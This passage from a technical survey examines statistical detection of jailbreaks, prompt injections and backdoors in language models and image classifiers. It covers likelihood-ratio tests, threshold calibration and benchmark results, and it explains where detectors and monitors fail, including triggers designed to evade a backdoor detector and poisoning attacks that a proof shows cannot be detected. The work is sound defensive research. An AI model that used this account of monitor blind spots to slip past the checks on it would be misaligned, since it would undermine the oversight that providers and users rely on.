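RCS is therefore a good contrastive score, and its high AUROC supports using it. But the Neyman–Pearson lemma does not show that it is the best test on the projected activations.

### The threshold RCS chooses

The lemma's test maximizes detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. Hua and colleagues instead choose the threshold that maximizes a weighted combination of balanced accuracy and F1 on held-out training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign inputs that raise no alarm. A percentage point of false alarms lowers it as much as a percentage point of misses, so it is highest when the threshold is a likelihood ratio of 1. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks. On a balanced sample,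 it is highest at a ratio slightly below 1. By contrast, a false-alarm rate of 1% in the bell-curve example requires a ratio of 14.

The resulting false-alarm rates are high. On LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version caught 97.2% of attacks with 15.2% false alarms, and the nearest-neighbour version caught 94.1% with 10.1%. On Qwen2.5-VL, false alarms ranged from 18% to 25% across the selected layers. The benign test set was deliberately hard and included harmless prompts that sound harmful, so ordinary traffic might cause fewer false alarms. The evaluation used equal numbers of benign and malicious examples, and with that split F1 can be fairly high despite many false alarms.

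A high AUROC does not guarantee a high detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. Hua and colleagues note that a provider could set the threshold for a false-alarm rate below 1%, and they infer from the high AUROC that detection would stay high. But if the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.986 would mean 78% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate and 51% at 0.1%. Detection could be much higher or lower if the curves had other shapes but the same AUROC.

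Azov and colleagues later compared the nearest-neighbour version with their own detector, using a matched calibration protocol. They chose thresholds that gave at most 0.1% false alarms on validation data. On the test images, with Phi-3.5 as the underlying model, the nearest-neighbour version flagged an average of 9% of benign inputs. Their own detector flagged no benign images once they had tuned its threshold for that model, although its fully tuned version reached a false-alarm rate of 0.5% on text. A service would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic.

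### The ratio between two language models

A language model assigns a probability to every text, so a provider can compute a likelihood ratio from two existing models without fitting a density. Li and colleagues propose using this ratio to detect jailbreaks. In their theory, a deployed model is a mixture of safe and unsafe modes of behaviour. If the unsafe mode gives a text a much higher probability than the whole model does, the model has probably entered the unsafe mode.

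Nobody can observe the unsafe mode directly, so the researchers used a stand-in. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, and compared it with the normal aligned version. Their score is

ln p_unaligned(text) − ln p_aligned(text).

They computed it once for the prompt and once for the answer. They compared it with a threshold on the aligned model's own probability, which amounts to a perplexity filter, and with a small neural network trained on activations. The detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate were:

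| Attack | Model ratio, prompt | Model ratio, answer | Perplexity, prompt | Perplexity, answer | Activation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0% | 8% | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| GCG | 0% | 3% | 58% | 15% | 96% |
| Multi-turn | 3% | 0% | 6% | 57% | 87% |
| Many-shot | 6% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| PAIR | 0% | 6% | 0% | 2% | 83% |
| Prefill | 8% | 5% | 8% | 42% | 100% |
| Miscellaneous | 0% | 10% | 6% | 20% | 66% |

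AutoDAN and PAIR generate readable jailbreaks automatically. Many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, and prefill attacks supply the first words of the answer.

The model ratio never caught more than 10% of any kind of attack. It caught none in six of its 14 results, although random alarms at the same rate would catch 1%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio does worse than existing methods and suggest that the stand-in for the unsafe mode may be the cause.

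A more basic problem is that the two probabilities do not describe the monitor's hypotheses. Their ratio is the best test of whether the aligned or the unaligned model wrote a prompt, but users and attack programs write the prompts, and neither model was trained to imitate ordinary users or attackers. The lemma therefore does not guarantee that the ratio is the best test for attacks.

For an answer, the deployed model m is the author whether or not the prompt x is an attack. If H1 means an attempted attack, the likelihood ratio for a prompt x and its answer y is

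p1(x, y)/p0(x, y) = (p1(x) · m(y|x)) / (p0(x) · m(y|x)) = p1(x)/p0(x).

The model's probability of giving the answer appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so it cancels, and the ideal test needs only the prompt. The answer, like the model's activations, can still make an attack easier to recognize, but it adds no information when the prompt's densities under attacks and under normal use are both known.

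The dataset in this experiment contains only successful attacks, so here it matters whether the answer is harmful. A ratio of model probabilities measures that only indirectly. A successful jailbreak also makes a harmful answer more probable under the aligned model, which pushes the ratio back towards 1 and may explain some of the misses.

If both modes' probabilities were available, the lemma would apply to testing whether the safe or the unsafe mode produced an answer. Dividing by the whole model's probability instead of the safe mode's would rank the answers to a given prompt in the same order, because the whole model is a weighted average of the two modes. But the weights may change from one prompt to the next, and a separately fine-tuned model may not match the unsafe mode.

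The activation classifier is closer to the test in the lemma, although it isn't called a likelihood-ratio test. It is trained on examples of attacks and normal use, so its odds estimate p1/p0 for the activations in those two samples.

### BaDExpert and backdoored image classifiers

An earlier method, *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023), also compared two models, but it obtained one of them from the attack itself. It was designed to detect inputs that trigger a backdoor in an image classifier. The defender has the suspect classifier and a small set of clean images, but does not know the trigger and has no examples of attacks.

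They fine-tuned one copy of the classifier on clean images with deliberately wrong labels. It soon forgot how to recognize normal images but still responded to the trigger, so they called it the backdoor expert. They fine-tuned a second copy on correct labels, which preserved its normal abilities and weakened the backdoor. For each new image x, the suspect classifier predicts a label y, and the score is

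(second copy's confidence in y) / (backdoor expert's confidence in y).

A low score suggests a backdoor. Suppose an image of a cat contains a trigger that makes the suspect classifier label it "dog". The backdoor expert might assign "dog" a confidence of 0.95 and the second copy only 0.05, for a score of about 0.05. On a clean image of a cat, the backdoor expert might assign "cat" a confidence of 0.02 and the second copy 0.90, for a score of 45.

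On CIFAR-10, BaDExpert had an average AUROC of 0.99 against 12 attacks. It cut their average success rate from 97.2% to 5.1% and lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images by only 0.9 percentage points. Its AUROC was 0.87 against a trigger that Xie and colleagues designed to evade the backdoor expert.

They justify the score with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, provided both copies are well calibrated. In a footnote, they say that they cannot ensure this and that they modified the rule slightly to suit the confidences they observed.

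Even with perfect calibration, the two confidences are probabilities of a label *given* an image. The likelihood ratio for the image and label together is

p1(x, y)/p0(x, y) = p1(x)/p0(x) · p1(y|x)/p0(y|x).

BaDExpert estimates only the second factor and takes its reciprocal. The lemma applies to a narrower problem, in which one of the two copies draws a label at random for a given image and the defender must decide which copy drew it. In practice, the suspect classifier computes the label from the image, so the label adds no information beyond the image itself.

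The missing factor, p1(x)/p0(x), can be decisive. If a trigger never occurs in ordinary images, the ratio is infinite for any image that contains it, whatever label the classifier predicts. But a defender who has never seen the trigger cannot estimate p1(x). The backdoor expert avoids this problem by using the suspect classifier's response to the trigger, which is already stored in the classifier's weights.

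## Attacks that differ from the examples

Examples of attacks cover only methods that somebody has already used and recorded, and future attackers may use others. A defender who has never seen a backdoor trigger faces an extreme case of this problem. The attack hypothesis, H1, is therefore usually a family of distributions p_θ, where θ identifies the kind of attack. Statisticians call such a hypothesis composite.

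Suppose a score s follows N(0,1) in normal use and N(θ,1) under attack, and that attacks can raise or lower it, as they can with perplexity. The log-likelihood ratio is θs − θ²/2, which rises with s if θ is positive and falls if θ is negative. A provider that wants to catch both kinds of attack with a single test must therefore accept less than the best possible detection rate against at least one of them.

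### Three tests for a family of attacks

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) uses whichever attack in the family fits the observation best:

G(x) = max over θ of p_θ(x)/p0(x).

If θ can be any number, the best-fitting mean is the score itself, so ln G = s²/2 and the test flags scores far from zero in either direction.

The mixture ratio, also called a Bayes factor, averages over the family and gives each attack a weight w_θ:

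B(x) = Σ w_θ · p_θ(x)/p0(x), where the weights add up to 1.

A provider that expects 90% of attacks to move the mean to 2 and 10% to move it to −2 would use the likelihood ratio 0.9 · exp(2s − 2) + 0.1 · exp(−2s − 2).

A union test runs a separate likelihood-ratio test for each attack and raises an alarm if any of them fires. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the separate false-alarm rates, so the provider divides the total rate it will allow among the tests. Here it might allow 0.9% for the upward-shift test and 0.1% for the downward-shift test.

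| Test at 1% false alarms | Scores it flags | Detection, mean 2 (expected) | Detection, mean −2 (unexpected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected attack only | above 2.33 | 37% | under 0.001% |
| GLR | above 2.58 or below −2.58 | 28% | 28% |
| Mixture, weights 90:10 | above 2.34 or below −3.44 | 37% | 8% |
| Union, budget 0.9% and 0.1% | above 2.37 or below −3.09 | 36% | 14% |

The mixture and union tests give some protection against unexpected attacks, and they still catch about as many attacks as the one-sided test when the provider's expectations are right. If 90% of attacks raise the score, as the provider expects, the mixture test catches 33.9% of all attacks, the union and one-sided tests each catch 33.5%, and the GLR test catches 28%. If only 10% do, the mixture test catches 10%, the union test 16%, the one-sided test 4%, and the GLR test still 28%.

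The mixture test has the highest average detection rate over the family of attacks, when the average uses the mixture's weights. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, because that average equals the detection rate against a single distribution, the weighted mixture of attacks. The weights are hard to choose because nobody knows how common unseen attacks will be.

A provider can multiply B by the prior odds of an attack because B is a genuine likelihood ratio. This doesn't work for G, because its fit adapts to chance variation in the observation. In this example G is never below 1, so no score, however ordinary, counts as evidence of normal use.

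Several detectors described earlier follow one of these patterns. A classifier trained on pooled attacks estimates a mixture ratio that weights each attack by its share of the pool. Guo and colleagues built a union test by running a classifier alongside a Mahalanobis detector and raising an alarm if either fired.

All three tests become more expensive as the family grows. Suppose there are several independent signals, each N(0,1) in normal use, and an attack moves one of them up or down by 4. A provider that knows which signal will move, and in which direction, can catch 95% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Otherwise it can run a union of two tests per signal, or a GLR test that allows any shift in all the signals at once:

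| Number of signals | Union test | Unrestricted GLR test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 76% | 58% |
| 100 | 55% | 11% |

For the unrestricted family, ln G is half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the one-class detector is a GLR test against shifts in every direction. A GLR test that allowed only one signal to move would flag the same observations as the union test. The one-class detector's extra loss therefore comes from allowing for attacks that move many signals at once, which do not occur here. A mixture with equal weights on the single-signal attacks would do at least as well as the union test, because it has the best average detection rate and these attacks are all equally hard to detect.

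None of these tests offers any guarantee against an attack outside its family. An attack that left the mean at 0 and halved the standard deviation would trigger each test in the first table less often than ordinary traffic does.

### A family that contains every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that including every conceivable attack does not solve this problem when the data are varied enough.

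In their setting, an attacker replaces some of a model's N training samples with samples from a backdoor distribution. The detector receives the trained model and some clean data, and must decide whether anyone tampered with the training set. Its error is the average of its false-alarm rate and its miss rate. The detector must keep this error below a fixed limit for every pair of clean and backdoor distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β, which means the two distributions barely overlap when β is small.

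Pichler and colleagues then make the detector's job easier by giving it the training set itself and the exact clean distribution. If the detector also knew the backdoor distribution, it could use the Neyman–Pearson test. Without that knowledge, its worst-case error is 50%, no better than guessing, if a sample can take infinitely many values. This holds for a training set of any finite size. If a sample can take K values, where K is large, keeping the error below ε requires at least about

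N = √(βK · ln(1/(2ε))).

With β = 0.001 and an error limit of 10%, this comes to more than 10⁹⁴² training samples for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and more than a billion even for Adult, a table of census records.

The proof uses an attack that is obvious to anyone who has the attacker's secret list. Suppose clean samples are spread evenly over a trillion possible values. The attacker picks a billion of these at random to form the list, then draws all 1,000 training samples from it. Only one clean sample in 1,000 would fall on the list, so a defender who had the list would notice the attack at once. To everyone else, each training sample looks like a random choice from the trillion values. The only clue would be a repeated value, which has a probability of about 0.05%.

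Averaged over all possible lists, any detector's detection rate can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. At least one list must be as hard to detect as the average. The mixture ratio B is nearly always close to 1 because the average of all these attacks is almost identical to normal data.

Pichler and colleagues extend the result to single inputs, which is closer to what a monitor does. If clean and backdoored inputs are equally common and can take infinitely many values, no detector can guarantee an error below 50%, even with access to the training set.

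The result depends on how much freedom the attacker has. The theorem does not require the backdoor to work, and training on a random list of images might not produce the behaviour the attacker wants. Detection could be easier if only attacks that change the model's behaviour counted. However, Pichler and colleagues also constructed an effective attack on a simple classifier, against a detector that examines the training data along one known direction. The attack replaced about half of the 150 training samples without changing the data's distribution along that direction. The classifier's decision boundary moved, but the detector found nothing unusual (p = 0.24).

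Detection is also easier when the data can take only a few values, because a detector can compare the histogram of the data with the clean histogram and catch any large difference. The chat service's scores, for example, fall into only five bins. Suppose half the requests in a batch are attacks that follow the attack histogram from the first example. A second theorem in the same paper implies that 470 requests are enough to keep both error rates below 10%, even if the service does not know the attack histogram. This guarantee covers only attacks that change the binned scores by at least as much. Reducing the data to a few bins makes detection possible, but it also hides every attack that leaves the binned scores unchanged.

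Pichler and colleagues conclude that a backdoor detector must rely on assumptions about the attacker, whether or not its designers state them. They also note that researchers have tested almost all published defences only on backdoored models, so the false-alarm rates on clean models are unknown.

### Fifteen detectors on unfamiliar inputs

The theorem does not rule out practical detectors, because they only have to catch the attacks that people use. How well they handle attacks unlike their training examples is an empirical question. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors of indirect prompt injection on the tool outputs they would screen inside a software agent.

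Two of the three test sets came from agent benchmarks. AgentDojo, which Gao also used, covers tasks such as banking and travel, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without any language model or attack, so every output was benign. Liu then planted attack text in the data, ran the same calls again, and counted any output that differed from the clean run as injected. Searching the outputs for the attack text would have missed some cases, because AgentDojo changes the line breaks when it formats its outputs.

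τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent, another public collection, to the names of products in the shop's catalogue. The third test set came from BIPIA, a benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

The table gives results for six of the detectors. The detection rates use a threshold set separately on each benchmark to give 1% false alarms. The false-alarm rates are for clean tool outputs at each detector's default threshold.

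| Detector | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
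| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Across all fifteen detectors, the rank correlation between these two benchmarks was 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. None of these values is statistically distinguishable from zero, although fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relation. Detection rates were low because many benign outputs scored higher than the attacks. Badly placed thresholds cannot explain the low rates, since Liu reset the thresholds for each benchmark.

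False-alarm rates were more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks, though Prismor was a clear exception. False-alarm rates on ordinary prose poorly predicted those on tool outputs. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged about 1% of emails but 30% of AgentDojo's clean outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. These errors matter because one flagged output can stop a whole task. At its default threshold, PIGuard would have blocked 60% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attack present, including one where the tool had only confirmed a password change.

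PIGuard's training data help explain its results. They contain 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including emails and tables with attacks inserted. The BIPIA test used only attacks that did not appear in the training data, but those attacks came from the same benchmark and were inserted into the same kinds of text.

PIGuard's training data also contain 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool outputs. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs containing one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine, so having seen an attack's words did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs led both agent benchmarks. Liu found no verbatim overlap between its training data and the attacks, but the data did include structured tool outputs with planted instructions.

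Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs similar in form to its training inputs. The PIGuard comparison supports this well because all the injected outputs had the same form. But the comparison includes only nine unfamiliar instructions, and only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs disclosed enough about their training data for an audit. The detection rates are also somewhat optimistic, since Liu set each threshold on the same benign outputs used for evaluation. On AgentDojo, a 1% false-alarm rate meant about six of 585 outputs.

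The detectors also missed different kinds of attack. On BIPIA, Sheltron caught 87% of injections that changed how the model answered the user's own question, but only 16% of those that planted actively harmful code. A general language model that Liu prompted to act as a judge caught 1% of the first kind and 61% of the second. A union test could exploit such differences, although each detector would get only part of the false-alarm budget. It would still struggle with injections that ask for a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, but no other detector or judge caught more than 39%.

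### Retraining as attacks change

A provider can also update its examples as new attacks appear. Piet and colleagues did this by retraining their detector every week on its own labels. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, its detection rate for jailbreaks was on average 3.9 percentage points higher than that of a detector trained only on the first month of data. In the last month, retraining monthly gave the same detection rate as retraining weekly.

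The retraining schedule mattered more when the detector started with less data. With one week of human labels and a 0.3% false-alarm rate, retraining every two months instead of weekly lowered detection from 97.3% to 95.5%, no better than not retraining at all. Retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about also worked badly, even though these should be the most informative. With a month of initial labels and a 1% false-alarm rate, using the most uncertain half of the data lowered detection from 99.8% to 97.8%.

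Self-labelling was possible because the attacks changed slowly, which was partly a result of how the researchers built the dataset. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates at random, favouring those with many votes or a rising vote count, and combined each with a harmful request. This is a plausible model of how jailbreaks spread, but it makes new attacks arrive gradually and then repeat often. The study also assumed that attackers did not try to evade the detector.

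Abrupt changes in attacks were much harder to detect. The researchers tested the retrained detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attack methods absent from the dataset. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks, and self-labelling cannot correct such misses.

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that identifies a jailbreak by its effect instead of its wording. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries. The system then adds the jailbreak to ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the original prompt. It should not flag an ordinary harmful request, because combining that request with others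 does not generally make a model answer them.

This method caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with a 1% false-alarm rate, so it was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar attacks. It also needs the model's answer and several further model calls, which makes it better suited to finding new examples for analysts than to blocking prompts in real time. It handles new wording by relying on a narrower assumption, that one jailbreak works for many requests, and it missed jailbreaks written for a single purpose.

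### Testing whether an attack is new

A provider can find out when its examples are out of date by testing whether current attacks resemble any known kind. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) develops such a test, defining a source as one attack method applied to one model. Both hypotheses assume that the prompts in a stream are attacks rather than normal use. The null hypothesis is that they come from one of K known sources, and the alternative is that they come from none of them.

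The detector reduces the model's activations for each prompt to at most 32 numbers and measures the squared Mahalanobis distance to the centre of each known source. It then converts each distance into a conformal p-value, which compares the prompt with n held-out prompts from that source:

p_k = (1 + the number of held-out prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1).

If 4 of 99 held-out prompts are at least as far from the centre as the new prompt, the p-value is 0.05 and −ln p is 3.0. For prompts that come from the source, −ln p averages about 1.

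Here the null hypothesis is composite, so the detector must reject every known source before it raises an alarm. Qian and colleagues average −ln p over the last ten prompts for each source and take the smallest average. Their detector, Persist-3, raises an alarm when this smallest average stays at or above a threshold for three steps in a row. If the averages for two known sources are 1 and 4, the first source fits the stream well and there is no alarm. If they are 3.5 and 4, neither source fits well. A union test, which raises an alarm when any one source is rejected, would produce false alarms because a prompt from one known source usually looks very unlike the others.

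They tested it with eleven attack methods on four open models, treating one method as unknown each time. Each stream had 1,000 prompts, and in the detection tests the unknown method took over halfway through. Persist-3 detected the change in 45.8% of streams. SR-DKW, an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. When a stream switched from one known source to another, Persist-3 raised an alarm 0.6% of the time and SR-DKW 0.3%.

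The misses were concentrated among methods that resembled a known one. Across the eleven methods, Persist-3's detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance from the nearest known source. Qian and colleagues prove that if a new source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no detector based on those p-values can tell them apart. This is harmless if the existing defences work equally well against both, but two attacks can have similar activations in 32 dimensions and still differ in ways that affect another detector's results.

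Qian and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks to measure what the test would add to an existing filter. When the test raised an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream. With Prompt Guard 2 as the filter, this increased the share of successful attacks intercepted from 30.4% to 37.4% for Persist-3 and to 40.0% for SR-DKW. These figures assume that escalation always prevents the harmful answer, and they come from streams that contained only attack prompts. Ordinary requests would probably fit none of the known attack sources either, so a live service would first need another detector to separate attacks from normal use. New attacks that this detector missed would never reach the test.

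## Choosing the threshold

A score only ranks requests, so the operator must also choose a threshold above which the service acts. Suppose the score follows N(0,1) in normal use and N(2,1) under attack, and the chat service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks.

### Fixing a rate or pricing the errors

The Neyman–Pearson approach fixes the false-alarm rate α, which determines the threshold and therefore the detection rate. With α at 0.1%, the threshold on the score is 3.09. On an average day, the service raises about 1,000 false alarms and catches 14 of the 100 attacks. This approach needs no estimate of the base rate, which *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* treats as unknown.

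The Bayesian approach minimizes the expected cost of errors. If b is the base rate, an alarm on a request x is the cheaper choice when

b · p1(x) · (cost of a miss) > (1 − b) · p0(x) · (cost of a false alarm).

Rearranging this gives a threshold on the likelihood ratio:

η = ((1 − b) × cost of a false alarm) / (b × cost of a miss).

If a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, η is 9,999/100, or about 100. The threshold on the score is then 1 + ½ ln 100 = 3.30, and the service raises an alarm whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 1%. Other prices give very different monitors:

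| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | η | False alarms per day | Attacks caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 480 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15,700 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 159,000 | 84 |

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of only 1% would be worse than no monitor. The service would have 10,000 false alarms and 63 misses, which together are as bad as 16,300 false alarms. Without a monitor, it would miss all 100 attacks, which is as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

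A provider that fixes the false-alarm rate α also implicitly chooses how bad it considers a miss relative to a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is 65, which is right if a miss is about 150 times as bad as a false alarm. If attacks fell to 10 a day, the same threshold would be right if a miss were about 1,500 times as bad.

Minimizing the total number of errors treats both kinds as equally bad, which seldom makes sense when attacks are rare. Here η would be 9,999, and the service would catch about one attack every two months. Xia and colleagues faced the same problem in detecting microblog posts about real strikes, which were scarce because of censorship. Standard classifiers missed between 67% and 100% of these posts. Versions of the same classifiers that limited the miss rate to 20% missed between 15% and 20%.

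The Bayesian rule is better if its inputs are right. But a provider seldom knows the base rate of attacks, and the harm from a missed attack can range from an embarrassing answer to help with a weapon. A limit on false alarms is easier to agree on, because staff can measure the complaints or review time each one causes.

### When most alarms are false

Of the 1,014 alarms that the service raises each day at α = 0.1%, only 14 (1.4%) are real. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described this problem for systems that look for break-ins in computer logs. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. These records form 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of those events are intrusions.

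If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises one false alarm a day, and 66% of its alarms are real. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 increases the false alarms to 100 a day, and only 2% of alarms are then real. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% while keeping the false-alarm rate at 1 in 100,000 reduces the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

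The odds that an alarm is real are

b/(1 − b) × detection rate/α.

For half of the chat service's alarms to be real, its detection rate would have to be 9,999 times its false-alarm rate. Because the bell curves overlap so much, this requires a threshold of about 5.4. At that threshold, the service would catch roughly one of the 3,000 attacks each month.

Axelsson assumed that one security officer with other duties would read the alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested to him that people lose trust in an alarm well before half its warnings are false, although nobody had tested this for computer intrusions. The absence of an alarm is hardly informative either. In the chat service, it lowers the probability that a request is an attack from 0.0100% to 0.0086%.

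How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. If it closes an account, a service cannot accept 986 false alarms in every 1,000. If it only sends the request to a slower, more accurate classifier, false alarms may do very little harm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a waiting-time policy as another middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.

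### Guarantees from a finite sample

The simplest way to aim for a given α is to use the empirical quantile, which means scoring a calibration set of ordinary requests and picking the threshold that a share α of the scores exceed. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on the same two bell curves. They simulated 1,000 datasets, each with about 500 ordinary scores, and aimed for a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Only about half of the thresholds met that limit, and cross-validation did no better.

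The conformal p-value that Qian and colleagues used for known attacks can also be calculated from n ordinary calibration requests. It is then the share of all n + 1 requests, including the new one, that score at least as high as the new one. The service raises an alarm when the p-value is at most α. If the new request is also ordinary, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the probability of an alarm is at most α. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a test at α = 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration requests to be able to raise an alarm.

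This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the provider might have drawn, so the threshold from any one set may have a false-alarm rate higher than the guaranteed one. With 999 calibration requests, the service flags any new request that scores above all of them. There is a 37% chance that the true false-alarm rate of this threshold is above 0.1%, and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%.

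Tong and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee. Sort the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and use the k-th as the threshold. Let q be the ideal threshold, which exactly a share α of ordinary traffic exceeds. The chosen threshold is too low only if at least k of the n scores fell below q. Each score falls below q with probability 1 − α, so the probability of choosing too low a threshold is

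v(k) = Σ C(n, j) · (1 − α)^j · α^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j scores out of n. The provider takes the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, the risk it will accept.

The safest choice is the largest score, k = n, for which the sum has only one term, (1 − α)^n. Setting this to at most δ gives the minimum sample size:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

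For α = 0.1% and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 2.9957/0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the provider needs 2,995 clean requests. With fewer, setting the threshold at the largest score does not give this guarantee, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that no lower score does either. For α = 5%, 59 requests are enough.

The extra confidence costs some detection because the threshold is usually higher than it needs to be. More calibration data reduce the loss:

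| Clean requests | Scores allowed above the threshold | Average true false-alarm rate | Detection at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.033% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.050% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 0.1% of them | 0.100% | 14% |

The rule controls only the false-alarm rate, and it does so for any score, even a useless one. A badly estimated likelihood ratio therefore lowers the detection rate, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds. Tong and colleagues keep the calibration set out of training by using half the ordinary data to fit the score and the other half to set the threshold.

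### When traffic changes after calibration

Tong and colleagues assume that ordinary requests are independent and share one distribution. Conformal p-values need only exchangeability, a slightly weaker property, which means that every ordering of the calibration requests and the new request is equally probable. Drift violates both assumptions. If ordinary scores have risen since calibration, a new ordinary request is more likely to rank near the top and get a p-value that is too small.

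Suppose the provider sets its threshold at the largest of 2,995 scores, which is typically about 3.4. If ordinary scores then rise by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate becomes 0.19%, almost twice the guaranteed limit. The rate stays within the limit only if scores rise by no more than about 0.3 standard deviations. With 100,000 calibration requests, the threshold is lower, and a rise of more than 0.05 standard deviations is enough to exceed the limit. More calibration data therefore improves detection but leaves less protection against drift.

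Prompt length can change the false-alarm rate much more than this. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes on short prompts, then tested them on long prompts made from ordinary coding requests and whole code repositories, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. One probe's false-alarm rate rose from 1.12% on short prompts to 82.14% on long ones. The probe they selected for further work scores short stretches of text and takes the highest result, and its rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%. A larger calibration set of short prompts would not have revealed how much the rates rise on long ones.

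A provider can recalibrate often on recent traffic, or set a separate threshold for each language, product or range of lengths. Both need more clean data. If each of 20 groups has its own guarantee at 95% confidence, there is a good chance that at least one guarantee fails. To have 95% confidence in all 20 at once, the provider can allow each a 0.25% risk of failure, which raises the minimum from 2,995 to 5,989 requests per group. Statisticians are also adapting the rule itself to changed populations. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* does this for choosing which patients to treat.

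### Many checks on one document

Detectors often split a long document into windows and flag the document if any window scores too high. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with the number of windows, as it does with the number of requests in a conversation. If each of 402 windows has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the detector flags a harmless document 98% of the time.

Lowering the false-positive rate for the whole document to 1% requires a rate of about 0.0025% per window. In the bell-curve example, the chance of catching an attack confined to one window then falls from 37% to 2%. The order-statistic rule would also require about 120,000 clean windows.

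Calibrating on whole documents is easier. The provider records the highest window score in each clean document and applies the rule to those maxima. For a 1% limit with 95% confidence, this takes only 299 documents, and the windows within a document need not be independent. The documents must resemble those the service will receive, including in length, because a threshold that suits 402 windows would be needlessly strict for a document with five.

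Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* that their detector needs thresholds that take length into account. An explosive prompt is a planted instruction that stays dormant until a trigger occurs, such as the user saying "thanks". At a 1% false-alarm rate, the existing classifiers they tested caught at most 52.7% of such prompts. Their detector, which can point to the window that contains the instruction, cut the attacks' success rate from 34.3% to 3.0% with a threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms.

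If a conversation or an account has no fixed number of checks, the provider has to limit false alarms over an unlimited time.

### Calibrated probabilities and deferral

Bayesian thresholds are easiest to apply when a detector's output is a trustworthy probability. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether models that supply such probabilities make better security decisions. They compared Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities, with two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-5.5 acting as a judge. The test set had 47,611 examples for detecting prompt injection.

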